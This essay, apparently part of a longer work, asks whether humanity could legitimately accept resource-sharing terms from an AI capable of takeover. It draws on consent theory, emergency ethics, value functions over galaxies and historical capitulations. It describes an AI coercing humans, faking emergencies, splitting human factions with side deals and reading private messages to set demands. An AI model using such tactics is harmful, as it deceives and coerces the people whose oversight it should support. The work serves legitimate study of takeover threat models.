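Because unborn people can't consent, many writers propose trusteeship instead. The present generation would look after the future as a guardian looks after a child's inheritance, which the guardian may spend only for the child's benefit. Hobbes, in *Of the Office of the Soveraign Representative*, describes government as a trust for the people's safety, and by safety he means more than "a bare Preservation".

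Trusteeship wouldn't forbid every settlement, because a guardian may sell part of an estate to save the rest. But it would count against a deal that benefited the living and left their descendants worse off. For example, people alive today might take most of Earth's output for the next few decades in return for a smaller share of the galaxies, leaving later generations with nearly all the loss and little of the benefit.

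The main objection to trusteeship is that nobody could hold the trustees to account. A child can grow up and sue a dishonest guardian, but most of the people who lost by a bad settlement would never exist to sue. Hobbes's sovereign similarly answers for his trust only to God. The trustees would also have to guess what people a million years from now will value, and could easily mistake their own preferences for those values.

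The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that which people are born depends on what earlier generations do. Most of those who lived under a settlement would therefore not have existed if humanity had fought. If their lives were good, it is hard to say that the settlement harmed them. This weakens the complaint that nobody asked them beforehand, although they might still have good reason to want different terms once they were alive.

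The third missing group is everyone outside the state or company that negotiates. Locke holds that nobody can come under another's political power without his own consent. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so an American president who accepted an AI's terms would have no mandate from the other 96%. The head of an AI company would have a mandate only from shareholders, and it would not extend to deciding what happens to the universe.

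Some political theorists would extend the decision to these outsiders through the all-affected principle, which says that everyone whose interests are affected by a decision should have a say in it. The main objection is that the principle is far too demanding. Robert Goodin, one of its best-known defenders, argued that applying it consistently would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Giving everyone a vote seems absurd for most decisions, but it's right for this one because a settlement would affect everyone.

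A harder problem is that the principle is not limited to humans. A settlement also affects the interests of the AI, if it has any, and those of its copies. An AI running ten billion copies of itself could outvote all humans. Supporters would therefore need a separate rule about whose interests count and how to count copies, and they would have to agree on it before the AI's deadline.

### When refusal probably means death

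The strongest reply is that insisting on consent could get everyone killed. Suppose the AI gives one government a day to answer, and refusal would almost certainly lead to extinction. Nobody could consult eight billion people in a day, let alone their descendants. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient who would die before he could be asked, and whoever can accept the AI's offer might be in a similar position to the doctor.

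Locke and Rousseau, who restrict what governments can give away, also leave room for this reply. Locke calls the preservation of mankind the fundamental law of nature and says no human rule is valid against it. Rousseau, in "The Dictatorship", a chapter of *The Social Contract*, allows a state to suspend its laws when its existence is at stake. He presumes the people's consent because he thinks it obvious that their first intention is that the state should not perish.

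Michael Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency takes the idea much further. As Lund (2011) summarises it in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, a nation fighting a just war may attack enemy civilians indiscriminately if this is genuinely necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that such an emergency could justify the Allied terror bombing of German cities early in the Second World War.

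If an emergency can excuse bombing cities, it should be able to excuse giving up uninhabited galaxies, which seems far less serious. But Walzer's doctrine concerns what a government may do to save the community it already represents. It doesn't explain how one government, or a company, could acquire the right to act for everybody else.

Critics argue that the exception contradicts Walzer's principles. He rejects utilitarianism, and he condemns terrorism by non-state groups, though they can also claim to be desperate. Lund answers that Walzer strictly limits the exception and that it fits the value he places on political community. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, notes that the philosopher John Rawls used the same doctrine to condemn the atomic attacks on Japan, so its conditions can rule out some acts as well as permit others.

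Those conditions would be hard to check in a negotiation with an AI. The signers would have to know that defeat was near and would be disastrous, and that they had no better option. Much of their evidence would come from the AI, which could fake an emergency by exaggerating its strength. Someone who stood to benefit personally from the settlement would have a motive to believe the AI's claims.

Refusal may also be less deadly than the reply assumes. Greenblatt expects a takeover to cause enough deaths to be an emergency by almost anyone's standard, but he puts the chance of extinction at only about 25%. A signer who treated extinction as certain would be claiming more than that estimate supports.

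Another critic of Walzer, the philosopher Brian Orend, thinks that extreme duress can excuse what a community does in a supreme emergency but can't justify it. An excuse protects whoever signs an agreement with an AI from blame without making the agreement valid. Locke's householder does nothing wrong by signing the robber's deed, and he still owns the house. A president who accepted an AI's terms to save billions of lives might deserve gratitude, and later generations could still say that the AI had no right to what it took.

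Rousseau similarly limits emergency power. His dictator can suspend laws but cannot make new ones, and must leave office after a short, fixed term that nobody can extend. Roman dictators served for six months, which was long enough to deal with the crisis but too short to pursue other plans. By analogy, necessity might authorise a government to stop the fighting, but permanently settling who owns the universe is a different kind of act and would need a better reason than lack of time.

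### The lives at stake in a war

If lack of consent rules out signing, it seems to rule out fighting as well, because a decision to fight would also bind people who had not agreed to it. Suppose 60% of the world's 8.2 billion people wanted to settle and 40% wanted to fight. Settling would override the wishes of about 3.3 billion people, while fighting would override those of about 4.9 billion and, in the running example, carry at least a 95% chance of losing. Children would have no vote in either case, and a lost war could prevent the unborn from ever living.

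Supporters of refusal can answer that refusing differs from accepting, because a government that refuses gives nothing away and the AI is to blame for any killing that follows. People also don't need permission to defend themselves, and Hobbes held that no promise could remove the right to self-defence.

That answer applies to someone who risks only their own life. Fighting an AI capable of takeover would probably mean wrecking data centres and power grids that other people depend on, or even using nuclear weapons, and it would expose everyone to the AI's response. In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu criticises Walzer for reserving the idea of supreme emergency for cases where a community kills innocent people intentionally. Neu thinks leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocents. If Neu is right, a government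 would need as strong a justification for war as for surrender.

The objection from consent is a reason to ask people whenever there is time, but not a reason to favour fighting over settling. A wide vote would give either choice more authority than a secret decision by a few officials. If there were no time, those in charge would have to choose what they honestly thought most people would accept, and they should give heavy weight to the opinions of those who would bear the worst losses.

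### Terms that people could revisit

People might need less authority to make a settlement that could later be undone. Mill reports Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that engagements involving personal relations or services should never be legally binding beyond a limited time. A temporary agreement with an AI would also come closer to meeting Rousseau's demand that each generation be able to accept or reject its government. For example, the two sides could agree to a 30-year truce in which neither attacked the other or launched probes into space. Governments sign truces without claiming a right to sign away their descendants' future.

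By Greenblatt's figures, a patient AI would lose less than 30 billionths of what it could eventually obtain from a 30-year delay. An AI would be much less willing to wait if it were racing a rival or expected humans to use the time to build weapons against it.

The ban on launches is essential because a settlement that allowed them would be permanent in practice, even if its terms included a review every 50 years.

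Humans could also lose most of their bargaining power by waiting. The AI in the running example would concede up to 14.5% today, but perhaps only 0.2% once it had become harder to hurt. If people refused to bind their descendants out of respect for their freedom to choose, those descendants would then have almost no options left.

A permanent settlement avoids this only if the AI can be held to it. Rousseau mocks the agreement between master and slave because the master keeps it only as long as he likes, and the slave must keep it as long as the master likes. A permanent treaty with an AI that nobody could punish would be much the same. Humans would gain little from its permanence, so they would have little reason to claim the extraordinary authority needed to sign it. But if they could enforce the terms, a permanent share might be worth far more to later generations than the right to renegotiate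 from weakness.

Humans could also stop resisting without signing anything. Rousseau would hand his purse to an armed brigand, but he denies that he would be obliged to if he could keep it. People who let the AI take the galaxies under protest would preserve their descendants' claim to them, though that claim might turn out to have little value. They would get no promise from the AI in return, but that would be a loss only if the AI would have kept it.

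## How much a small share of the future is worth

Two people who agree about the AI's strength and honesty can still respond differently to its offer if they disagree about how quickly extra resources stop adding value.

Let u(s) be the value that people place on a share s of future resources, on a scale where having nothing is worth 0 and having everything is worth 1. Let q be the chance that humans win a war and d the fraction of resources that the war destroys. They should accept s if

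u(s) ≥ q·u(1 − d) + (1 − q)·u(0).

The right side is the value of fighting. Since u(0) is 0, the rule in the running example requires u(s) to be at least 0.05 × u(0.9). The rule assumes the AI will keep its word, and people who doubt this should ask for more.

The function u describes the gambles a person would take. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define value this way in *No Easy Eutopia*, from the Better Futures essay series. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is better than the second for certain. Someone who would swap a guaranteed 1% of the universe for a 30% chance of all of it, but not for a 20% chance, has a u(1%) between 0.2 and 0.3. Their reason might be that they see little use for more galaxies or that they dislike risk, and this definition doesn't distinguish between the two.

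### The smallest acceptable share

Under linear value, u(s) is simply s, and the minimum is the familiar 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%.

Under bounded value, no amount of resources can push the total above a fixed ceiling. A simple example is

u(s) = s(1 + k)/(s + k),

where k is the share that provides about half of the value of the whole universe. If k is 0.001, about 4 million galaxies are worth half as much as 4 billion. Winning 90% of the universe is then almost as good as winning all of it, so fighting is worth just under 0.05. The share with the same value is 0.05k/(1 + k − 0.05), or about 0.005%.

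Logarithmic value lies between these two in that it has no ceiling but rises ever more slowly. Each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses it to model two great powers competing for 10,000 units of resources, where the loser keeps one unit. At even odds, either power would value a guaranteed 100 units as much as the contest. A power with a 5% chance of winning would settle for about 1.6 units.

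A plain logarithm breaks down if the loser keeps nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and any risk of total defeat would outweigh everything else. Adding a small starting amount m avoids this:

u(s) = log(1 + s/m)/log(1 + 1/m).

The table sets m at a billionth of the universe, Greenblatt's rough upper bound on the resources needed to preserve Earth. Its last row describes people who care only about humanity's survival on an Earth-sized share. Unless they were certain to win, they would accept any offer large enough for that, and a larger offer would be worth no more to them.

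| View of value | Least acceptable share with a 5% chance of winning | Least acceptable share with a 50% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.5% (186 million galaxies) | 45% (1.9 billion galaxies) |
| Bounded, k = 0.001 | 0.005% (217,000 galaxies) | 0.1% (4 million galaxies) |
| Logarithmic, from a billionth | 0.0000002% (7 galaxies) | 0.003% (124,000 galaxies) |
| Survival only | Enough to preserve Earth | Enough to preserve Earth |

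An offer of 4.5%, which linear valuers find barely acceptable, gives people with the bounded function about 98% of everything they want. Disagreement about the odds of winning also matters much less to people with the bounded function. Linear valuers would refuse even the AI's largest concession, 14.5%, if they thought their chance of winning was above about 16%. People with the bounded function would refuse it only if they were more than 99% sure of winning.

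Although people with the bounded function are easy to satisfy, they should bargain for more than the first offer if they can. An offer of 0.005% leaves them no better off than fighting would. An offer of 1% would raise their outcome from 5% to 91% of the possible value, and would reduce the AI's share of the universe by less than one percentage point.

The logarithmic result depends heavily on the level of resources from which value is counted. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10⁵² lives. If value is counted from the resources needed for one life, the first millionth of the universe provides 46 of the 52 tenfold increases, or 88% of the total value. Someone who values resources this way has little reason to risk a war for the rest. But they would also choose guaranteed resources for about 400 lives over a 5% chance of resources for 10⁵², which hardly anyone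 would do. If value is counted from a billionth of the universe instead, the first millionth provides only about a third of the total value.

### The case for counting every galaxy

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even if everyone remains biological. But he concluded that a utilitarian who wants the largest total of happy lives should care more about preventing existential catastrophe than about speed. The universe will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a small part of it, while a catastrophe wastes nearly all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, if value is linear in resources, each percentage point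 of the universe ceded to an AI that does nothing good with it is an enormous loss.

The argument for linear value is that distant places contribute value separately. If a planet full of flourishing people is good, a second one in another galaxy seems just as good, and its value should not depend on how many others exist elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies within reach, about five times the estimate used here. On that count, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest unused would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

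They also describe a choice that makes linear value look fanatical. In their "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives in our solar system, with very little suffering among animals or machines. The alternative is a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the universe, with extinction otherwise. Linear value favours the gamble by a huge margin. A linear valuer who refused the AI's offer for a small chance of a better future would be making much the same choice for everyone else.

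This is a strong reason to suspect that value levels off, but it is hard to say what the ceiling applies to. It might apply to the value of the whole universe, which may be vastly larger than the part we can reach and may contain a great many other civilisations. Humanity would then add only a tiny fraction of the total, and over such a small range a smooth curve is almost straight, so value would rise nearly in proportion to the resources humanity controls. Someone with this view should bargain like a linear valuer.

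The low minimums in the table require a ceiling on the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think views with such a ceiling have serious problems. One is that they can favour an option over another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value. Another arises if good and bad things have separate ceilings. If a utopia around one star is enough to get halfway to the ceiling on good things, then a single star system's worth of misery is about as bad as that utopia is good.

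That second problem matters to a settlement because the AI would control most of the places where suffering could occur. People with this view would get nearly all the good they wanted from a small human share, but they would still care intensely about what happened in the AI's galaxies. A term that barred the AI from creating suffering minds could be worth more to them than a million extra galaxies, if they could enforce it.

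For linear valuers, how a share is used can matter more than its size. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than typical ones, as the best human experiences seem far better than ordinary ones. If the best use were 100 times as valuable as the typical use, 4.5% of the universe put to the best use would be worth 4.5 times as much as all of it used typically. If people would use resources equally well after defeating the AI, this doesn't lower the minimum share they would accept. But time to reflect and freedom to choose how to use their share could be worth more to them than additional territory.

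### People who need only a little

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. The first gives everything to humans, the second gives everything to the super-beneficiaries, and the third gives humans 0.01% and the super-beneficiaries the rest. For a total utilitarian, the third is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human perspective, it may be at least 90% as desirable as humans having everything, because even 0.01% would make people astronomically rich.

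That judgement implies that people approach the ceiling at a much smaller share than in the table. For u(0.01%) to equal 0.9, k has to be about 0.00001, and the smallest acceptable share in the running example falls to about 2,400 galaxies. With k at 0.001, the same 0.01% would provide only 9% of the possible value. Both bounded functions seem like reasonable descriptions of someone who doesn't need billions of galaxies, but their values differ by a factor of ten at a share that a real negotiation might well involve.

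The utilitarian half of Shulman and Bostrom's comparison assumes that the other party consists of minds with extraordinarily good lives, so it does not apply to a misaligned AI, which might fill its galaxies with nothing of value. The human half still applies because it concerns only what people can do with 0.01% of the resources.

Some hold that only people who already exist matter morally. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, being able to support trillions of future lives adds no value by itself. If today's 8.2 billion people divided the bounded minimum of 217,000 galaxies equally, each would own more than 6 million stars, assuming galaxies the size of the Milky Way.

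It is hard to show that existing people would have no use for more than a small share. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that selfish desires can also be linear in resources. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, want twice as many blissful copies of themselves, or collect galaxies for their own sake. They might also want more than their rivals have, in which case no fixed amount would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom add that a digital person could buy faster hardware to fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year, with benefits that grow almost in proportion to spending until speeds approach technical limits.

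If only existing people count, we also have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations, and few would accept that. Most people who are drawn to this view probably give extra weight to those now alive without ignoring future people.

### Holding more than one view

Many people have both kinds of preference. They want comfort and safety for themselves and their families, which a small share could provide, but they also want the universe to contain as much good as possible. Forethought expects people to satisfy their selfish desires sooner than their altruistic ones as they get richer, so a larger part of any extra wealth would go to altruism. The evidence from today's billionaires is discouraging. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year.

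The two preferences are easy to combine, but the combination is hard to justify. In the running example, a person who gives equal weight to the linear function and to the bounded one with k at 0.001 has a minimum of about 0.01%. This is only twice the purely bounded figure, so the linear part hardly affects the answer. If the linear part counts a hundred times as much, the minimum rises to about 3.6%.

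Equal weighting depends on the decision to score the whole universe as 1 on both functions, so it is less neutral than it seems. Moorhouse and MacAskill show why that decision is odd with an example from the 1920s, when astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who rescaled linear value to keep the total at 1 would have had to give each known galaxy less than a billionth of its former weight. Learning that more is at stake should not make a view that cares about quantity almost irrelevant. The comparison methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible give linear value more influence, though they call such comparisons thorny and reach no firm conclusion about which method is right.

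Someone unsure about these questions therefore has no safe default. Under equal weighting, they should accept almost any offer that matters to living people, but the alternatives can bring the minimum acceptable offer back close to 4.5%.

### What surveys can reveal

Nobody has measured how much ordinary people value a galaxy, but evidence about smaller quantities suggests that people's valuations often depend only weakly on quantity. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

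Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Daniel Kahneman proposed that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and put a price on that image. Other researchers dispute how general the result is, and the economist Richard Carson found that in most surveys of this kind, people do offer to pay more for larger quantities. The amounts seldom rise in proportion, however.

Taken literally, the answers about birds imply that value levels off almost immediately as the number of birds grows. But few respondents would defend the claim that 200,000 birds matter barely more than 2,000, and most would probably correct themselves if they saw the numbers side by side. Similarly, if people accepted 0.05% of the universe because they couldn't picture the other 99.95%, their consent would be weak evidence that the rest had no value to them.

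Proportions can mislead people in the opposite direction. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People seemed to care about the fraction saved as well as the number. They might therefore see the same offer as an insult if it were described as a twentieth of one per cent, but as unimaginable wealth if it were described as 2 million galaxies.

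People's judgements also change when someone describes the future to them. In experiments published in 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the step from 80% to everyone was a larger loss than the step from no deaths to 80%. When the researchers told people that survivors would go on to a very long and much better future, about three-quarters thought so. So most people care about the long-term future when someone describes it to them. But the experiments compared a great future with none, so they don't show whether the same people would have been satisfied with a great future on a thousandth of the galaxies.

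People who choose early, before they understand what they are giving up, can lose a lot. Forethought gives the example of the vouchers that the Russian government gave its citizens in the 1990s, each representing a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became enormously rich. People's idea of what is enough may also grow. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to how someone who gets what they wanted soon wants more. A share that seems ample to people on one planet might seem small to their descendants after a thousand years of growth.

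None of this shows that considered values are linear. People choosing between common-sense utopia and the 0.001% gamble can compare both options directly, and many would surely still choose the utopia after thinking about it for as long as they liked. That preference deserves more weight than the answers about birds. It might reflect a dislike of near-certain extinction, which would support accepting a small share at odds of 5%, but much less so at odds of 50%.

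### When humans disagree

People who value resources differently can gain by trading. Forethought gives the example of a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants the greatest total well-being. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy, both groups would get a future close to the best they could imagine.

The same kind of trade could make a settlement acceptable to more people. Suppose humanity consists of two camps that would each own half of whatever humans ended up with, and the AI offers 4% of future resources. One camp values resources linearly. Its half of the offer is 2% and its half of the expected result of war is 2.25%, so it wants to fight. The other camp has the bounded function with k at 0.001, so 2% of resources gives it 95% of what it wants. It could give half of its share to the linear camp and still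 get 91% of what it wants, far more than the 5% it could expect from war. The linear camp would then have 3% of resources and prefer to settle.

With transfers like this, the lowest offer that both camps would accept falls from 4.5% to about 2.26%. If the linear camp were entitled to only 1% of humanity's holdings, it would fall to about 0.05%. These figures assume that each camp would keep its own portion after a victory. If linear valuers expected to buy out the others for little after winning, they would have more to gain from a war and would demand a larger offer.

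If the AI's offer is too small, no transfer between the camps can make it acceptable to both. If it offered the two equal camps 0.5%, the bounded camp could give the linear camp all of its galaxies and the linear camp would still do better by fighting. Half of humanity would welcome the settlement with relief, while the other half would see it as giving up more than three-quarters of what they could expect from a war.

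Insurance cannot close this gap either. Forethought describes a deal between Annie, who is risk-neutral, and Bob, who values resources logarithmically. Either both will own 100 units or both will own 10, with equal probability. Bob pays Annie 30 units if the outcome is good, and she pays him 8 if it is bad. Annie's expected holding rises from 55 to 66, and Bob's position becomes as good as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6. The deal works because Annie still has something to pay with when the outcome is bad. If humans lost a war for the universe and were left with nothing, the linear valuers could not compensate everyone else as promised.

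Linear valuers might then resist on their own, and the AI's response could harm everyone. A few people who controlled nuclear weapons or an off-switch could force a war that the majority had rejected. Threatening to do so could also win them resources, since the other camp would give some up to prevent a war. People with modest wants would therefore have a reason to claim that only billions of galaxies would satisfy them.

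An AI that understood the disagreement could exploit it by offering the easily satisfied camp a separate deal. That camp might accept a few hundred thousand galaxies and stop fighting, which would lower both the linear camp's chance of winning and the smallest share it would accept. If that chance fell from 5% to 1%, the linear camp would settle for 0.9% of future resources, even if winning would have given it everything that survived the war. The two camps might have obtained as much as 14.5% by bargaining together.

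## What weaker states have done when faced with overwhelming power

Nobody has yet received an offer like this from an AI, but many governments have received demands from states that could almost certainly defeat them, and some yielded while others fought. Their choices are among the few real examples of people deciding whether to accept bad terms from a much stronger party.

### Melos

In 416 BC, during a pause in its war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small Aegean island that had stayed out of its empire. Thucydides, an Athenian general who wrote the main history of the war, presents the negotiations as a dialogue. He was in exile at the time and probably composed much of it himself, so it is better evidence of how Greeks reasoned about submitting to a stronger power than of what the negotiators said.

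The Athenians offered Melos a place in their alliance, in which the Melians would pay tribute and keep their land. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss whether this was just, because they thought justice counted only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They argued instead that the offer served both sides, since the Melians would escape destruction and Athens would gain more from an intact city than from a ruined one. Fearon's model also starts from the observation that both sides can do better by settling than by fighting.

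The Melians asked to stay neutral, and the Athenians replied that their subjects would see Melian neutrality as a sign of Athenian weakness. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a commentary on the war in Syria, points out that the Melians could always refuse to submit, which put Athens' standing at risk. They did refuse, because they thought that luck might favour them in battle and that the gods would support the just side. They also expected help from Sparta, which had founded their city, and considered it cowardly to give up 700 years of independence without a fight.

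The Athenians answered that hope is dangerous for people who stake everything on it, and that Sparta would not cross a sea that Athens controlled. They also said there was no disgrace in accepting moderate terms from the greatest city in Greece. Melos refused, and Athens besieged it. The Melians twice captured part of the Athenian lines, but Sparta sent no help, and the Melians surrendered that winter. The Athenians killed the men they captured and sold the women and children into slavery. About a decade later, Sparta won the war and brought the surviving Melians home.

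The Melian leaders did not let the Athenian envoys speak to the people. A few officials heard the offer and rejected it for everyone, including those Athens later enslaved.

### States that fought

On 2 August 1914, Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to agree to let the German army march through to attack France. Germany promised to leave after the war, pay for any damage and guarantee Belgium's independence. Belgian leaders did not expect to defeat Germany alone, since their field army of about 117,000 faced several hundred thousand men. But Britain had guaranteed Belgian neutrality in 1839, and they hoped to hold out until British and French troops arrived. Belgium refused, saying that accepting would sacrifice the nation's honour and betray its duties to Europe.

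Germany occupied nearly all of Belgium for four years, and its soldiers killed more than 5,000 Belgian civilians in the first months. Belgium recovered its independence when Germany lost the war. Luxembourg, which Germany occupied in the same week, protested but did not fight, and it also recovered its independence when Germany lost.

Finland's refusal in 1939 is harder to judge. Stalin wanted to push Leningrad's defences outwards before any German attack. As the political scientist Todd Sechser describes in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Stalin asked for a naval base on the Hanko peninsula, a new border on the Karelian isthmus, and the use of Finnish ports and several islands. In return, he offered Finland a larger but thinly settled area further north.

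The Soviet population was about 50 times as large as Finland's, according to Hanson's *Ukraine and the Winter War, 1939-1940*, and Britain and France were slow to help because they doubted that Finland could survive. Marshal Mannerheim, who would command the Finnish army, urged concessions, while the foreign minister, Eljas Erkko, thought Stalin was bluffing. The government refused to make concessions, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. Finland faced the attack alone, according to Kivimäki's *Three Wars and Their Epitaphs* (2021).

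In the Winter War of 1939–40, the Finns fought far better than Stalin expected, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. *Forging the Will to Fight* (Paché, 2026) uses the war to show how a small state can offset its disadvantages through the way it organises its society. But after more than three months Finland asked for peace, and it had to cede more territory than Stalin had first demanded. About 25,000 Finns had died, and some 400,000 lost their homes.

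Judged by territory alone, the refusal was a mistake, but fighting saved Finland's independence if Stalin intended from the start to destroy the Finnish state. The evidence of his intent is mixed. Soon after the invasion he set up a communist government for Finland, and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a history of Finland's relations with the Soviet Union, counts two failed attempts by Stalin to destroy the Finnish state during the Second World War. However, he also reduced his demands at several points in the talks, which suggests that he would have settled for less at the time.

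Paraguay fought on longer than either and suffered far more. Its dictator, Francisco Solano López, attacked Brazil in 1864 and Argentina in 1865, so it was not simply the victim of a demand. He began with a larger army than Brazil kept in peacetime, but the support he hoped for from opponents of the Argentine government never came. Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, with more than 10 million people against Paraguay's 450,000 or so, agreed to fight until they had removed him from power. They also claimed large areas of land.

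Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, met the Argentine president in September 1866 to discuss peace, but Argentina and its allies still insisted that López give up power, and he refused. Ten days later his army won a major defensive battle, which may have encouraged him to keep fighting. The war continued until Brazilian soldiers killed him in 1870. Historians' estimates of Paraguay's losses range from under a fifth of the population to more than 60%. The country survived partly because Brazil and Argentina each wanted to keep it from the other.

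### States that yielded

In the same autumn that he made demands of Finland, Stalin demanded military bases from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and promised in return to respect their sovereignty. All three governments agreed. Estonia had about 1.1 million people and faced some 160,000 Soviet troops on its border, and no ally could reach it.

In June 1940, the Soviet Union demanded that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania form new governments and admit as many Soviet troops as it chose to send. Soviet soldiers were already inside all three countries. Lithuania's president, Antanas Smetona, wanted at least token resistance, but his ministers overruled him and he fled. The Soviet Union annexed all three states that August and deported about 40,000 of their people in a few days the following June. The three states regained their independence in 1991.

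These cases come close to a controlled comparison, because Stalin made similar opening demands of four neighbours within weeks. Finland fought and kept its own government, while Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania yielded and lost theirs. The bases the Baltic states granted him in 1939 also made resistance almost impossible in 1940, just as giving up a mountain pass weakens a state against later demands in Fearon's theory. But Finland was larger, and its forests and winter favoured the defence. If Estonia had fought in 1939, it might still have been annexed, with many more deaths.

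Denmark did much better by yielding. On 9 April 1940, German troops crossed the border while the German envoy demanded that Denmark accept occupation without a fight. Germany promised to leave Denmark's territory and political independence intact. The Danish army had about 15,000 men, many of them barely trained, and German bombers were flying over Copenhagen. The army's commander wanted to fight, but the king and government gave in within hours, after 16 Danish soldiers had died.

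For three years Germany kept much of its promise. Danish ministers, courts and police stayed in place, and Denmark held a parliamentary election in March 1943. That August, after strikes and sabotage, Germany demanded harsher measures, including the death penalty for saboteurs. The Danish government refused and stopped functioning.

Germany showed restraint in occupied Denmark largely because it wanted Danish food and a quiet occupation that needed few troops. An AI capable of taking over would lose any similar reason to keep its word once it no longer needed people's help.

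Outside events also rescued most of the losers, whether they had fought or yielded. Germany's defeat freed Belgium and Denmark, Sparta's victory brought the Melians home, and the Soviet Union's collapse let the Baltic states regain independence. People who lost to an AI, or who yielded to one that broke its promises, would probably not be rescued.

### Japan's late surrender

In August 1945, Japan's leaders were deciding whether to end a war they had almost certainly lost. On 26 July, the Allies had demanded that Japan's armed forces surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction". Within two weeks, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, the Soviet Union declared war, and a second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki.

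The six men on Japan's supreme war council still split evenly. Three were willing to surrender if the emperor could keep his position. The other three also wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and avoid or limit any occupation. They hoped to inflict so many casualties on an invasion that the Allies would offer better terms. In terms of Fearon's model, they were trying to raise the stronger side's cost of war.

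Emperor Hirohito broke the deadlock in favour of surrender on 10 August. The American reply did not settle whether he could stay on the throne, and the council divided again. He had to intervene again on 14 August, and that night a group of officers tried to stop the surrender by seizing the palace.

Historians disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet attack mattered more in Japan's surrender. The attack ended Japan's plan to have Moscow mediate, its last hope of outside help. Some also think that an earlier, clear promise about the emperor would have shortened the war. If so, an AI that wanted a quick settlement would do well to firmly guarantee whatever people cared about most, which might be their lives and the Earth, rather than only offering them a larger share of resources. Japan also had an emperor whose decision nearly everyone obeyed, whereas the world's governments have nobody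 with that authority to settle a disagreement among them.

### What the data show

Dramatic cases might mislead readers about how weaker states usually behave. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened to use force if it did not. It excludes threats made during a war, such as the Allied demand to Japan, and threats against rebels or other non-state groups. The target complied in full in 87 cases (41.4%).

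| Type of threat | Number of threats | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had a nuclear advantage | 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilised troops or made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger did neither | 48 | 12.5% |

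States were less likely to comply with threats from stronger opponents. Taken at face value, this suggests that humans would probably refuse an AI's demand. But these comparisons do not adjust for other differences between the cases, and they count partial compliance as failure, so a weak state that gave up half of what a great power wanted would be recorded as having refused.

Sechser's later bargaining model explains why strength might go with failure. Imagine that a challenger has an 80% chance of winning a war. It faces a target whose own cost of fighting is either 2% or 10% of the prize, and it does not know which. Either kind of target would accept a demand for 82% of the prize, but only the one with the higher cost would accept a demand for 90%. The challenger should risk the larger demand if the chance of facing the tougher target is below

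(c_w − c_t)/(c_w + c_C),

where c_w is the weaker target's cost of war, c_t the tougher target's and c_C the challenger's own. If war would cost the challenger 10%, this threshold is 40%. If war would cost it only 1%, the threshold rises to about 73%, so it should make the larger demand even when the target will more likely than not refuse. Strong states fail more often in this model because they can afford to ask for too much.

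An AI that could win with little damage would have the same incentive. It might be better than Stalin at predicting how people respond. His negotiators kept pointing at a map and asking "would you perhaps give up this island?", and the Finns refused. An AI that had learned from vast amounts of human writing and could read governments' private messages might know almost exactly how much they would concede. It could then demand that much, and in the model the target always accepts when the challenger knows the target's costs.

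Reputation is another part of the explanation. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that a state that gives in may expect further demands, so yielding is worthwhile only if the challenger demands less or pays it. Powerful challengers tend to underestimate this concern and therefore offer too little. He illustrates the argument with Finland.

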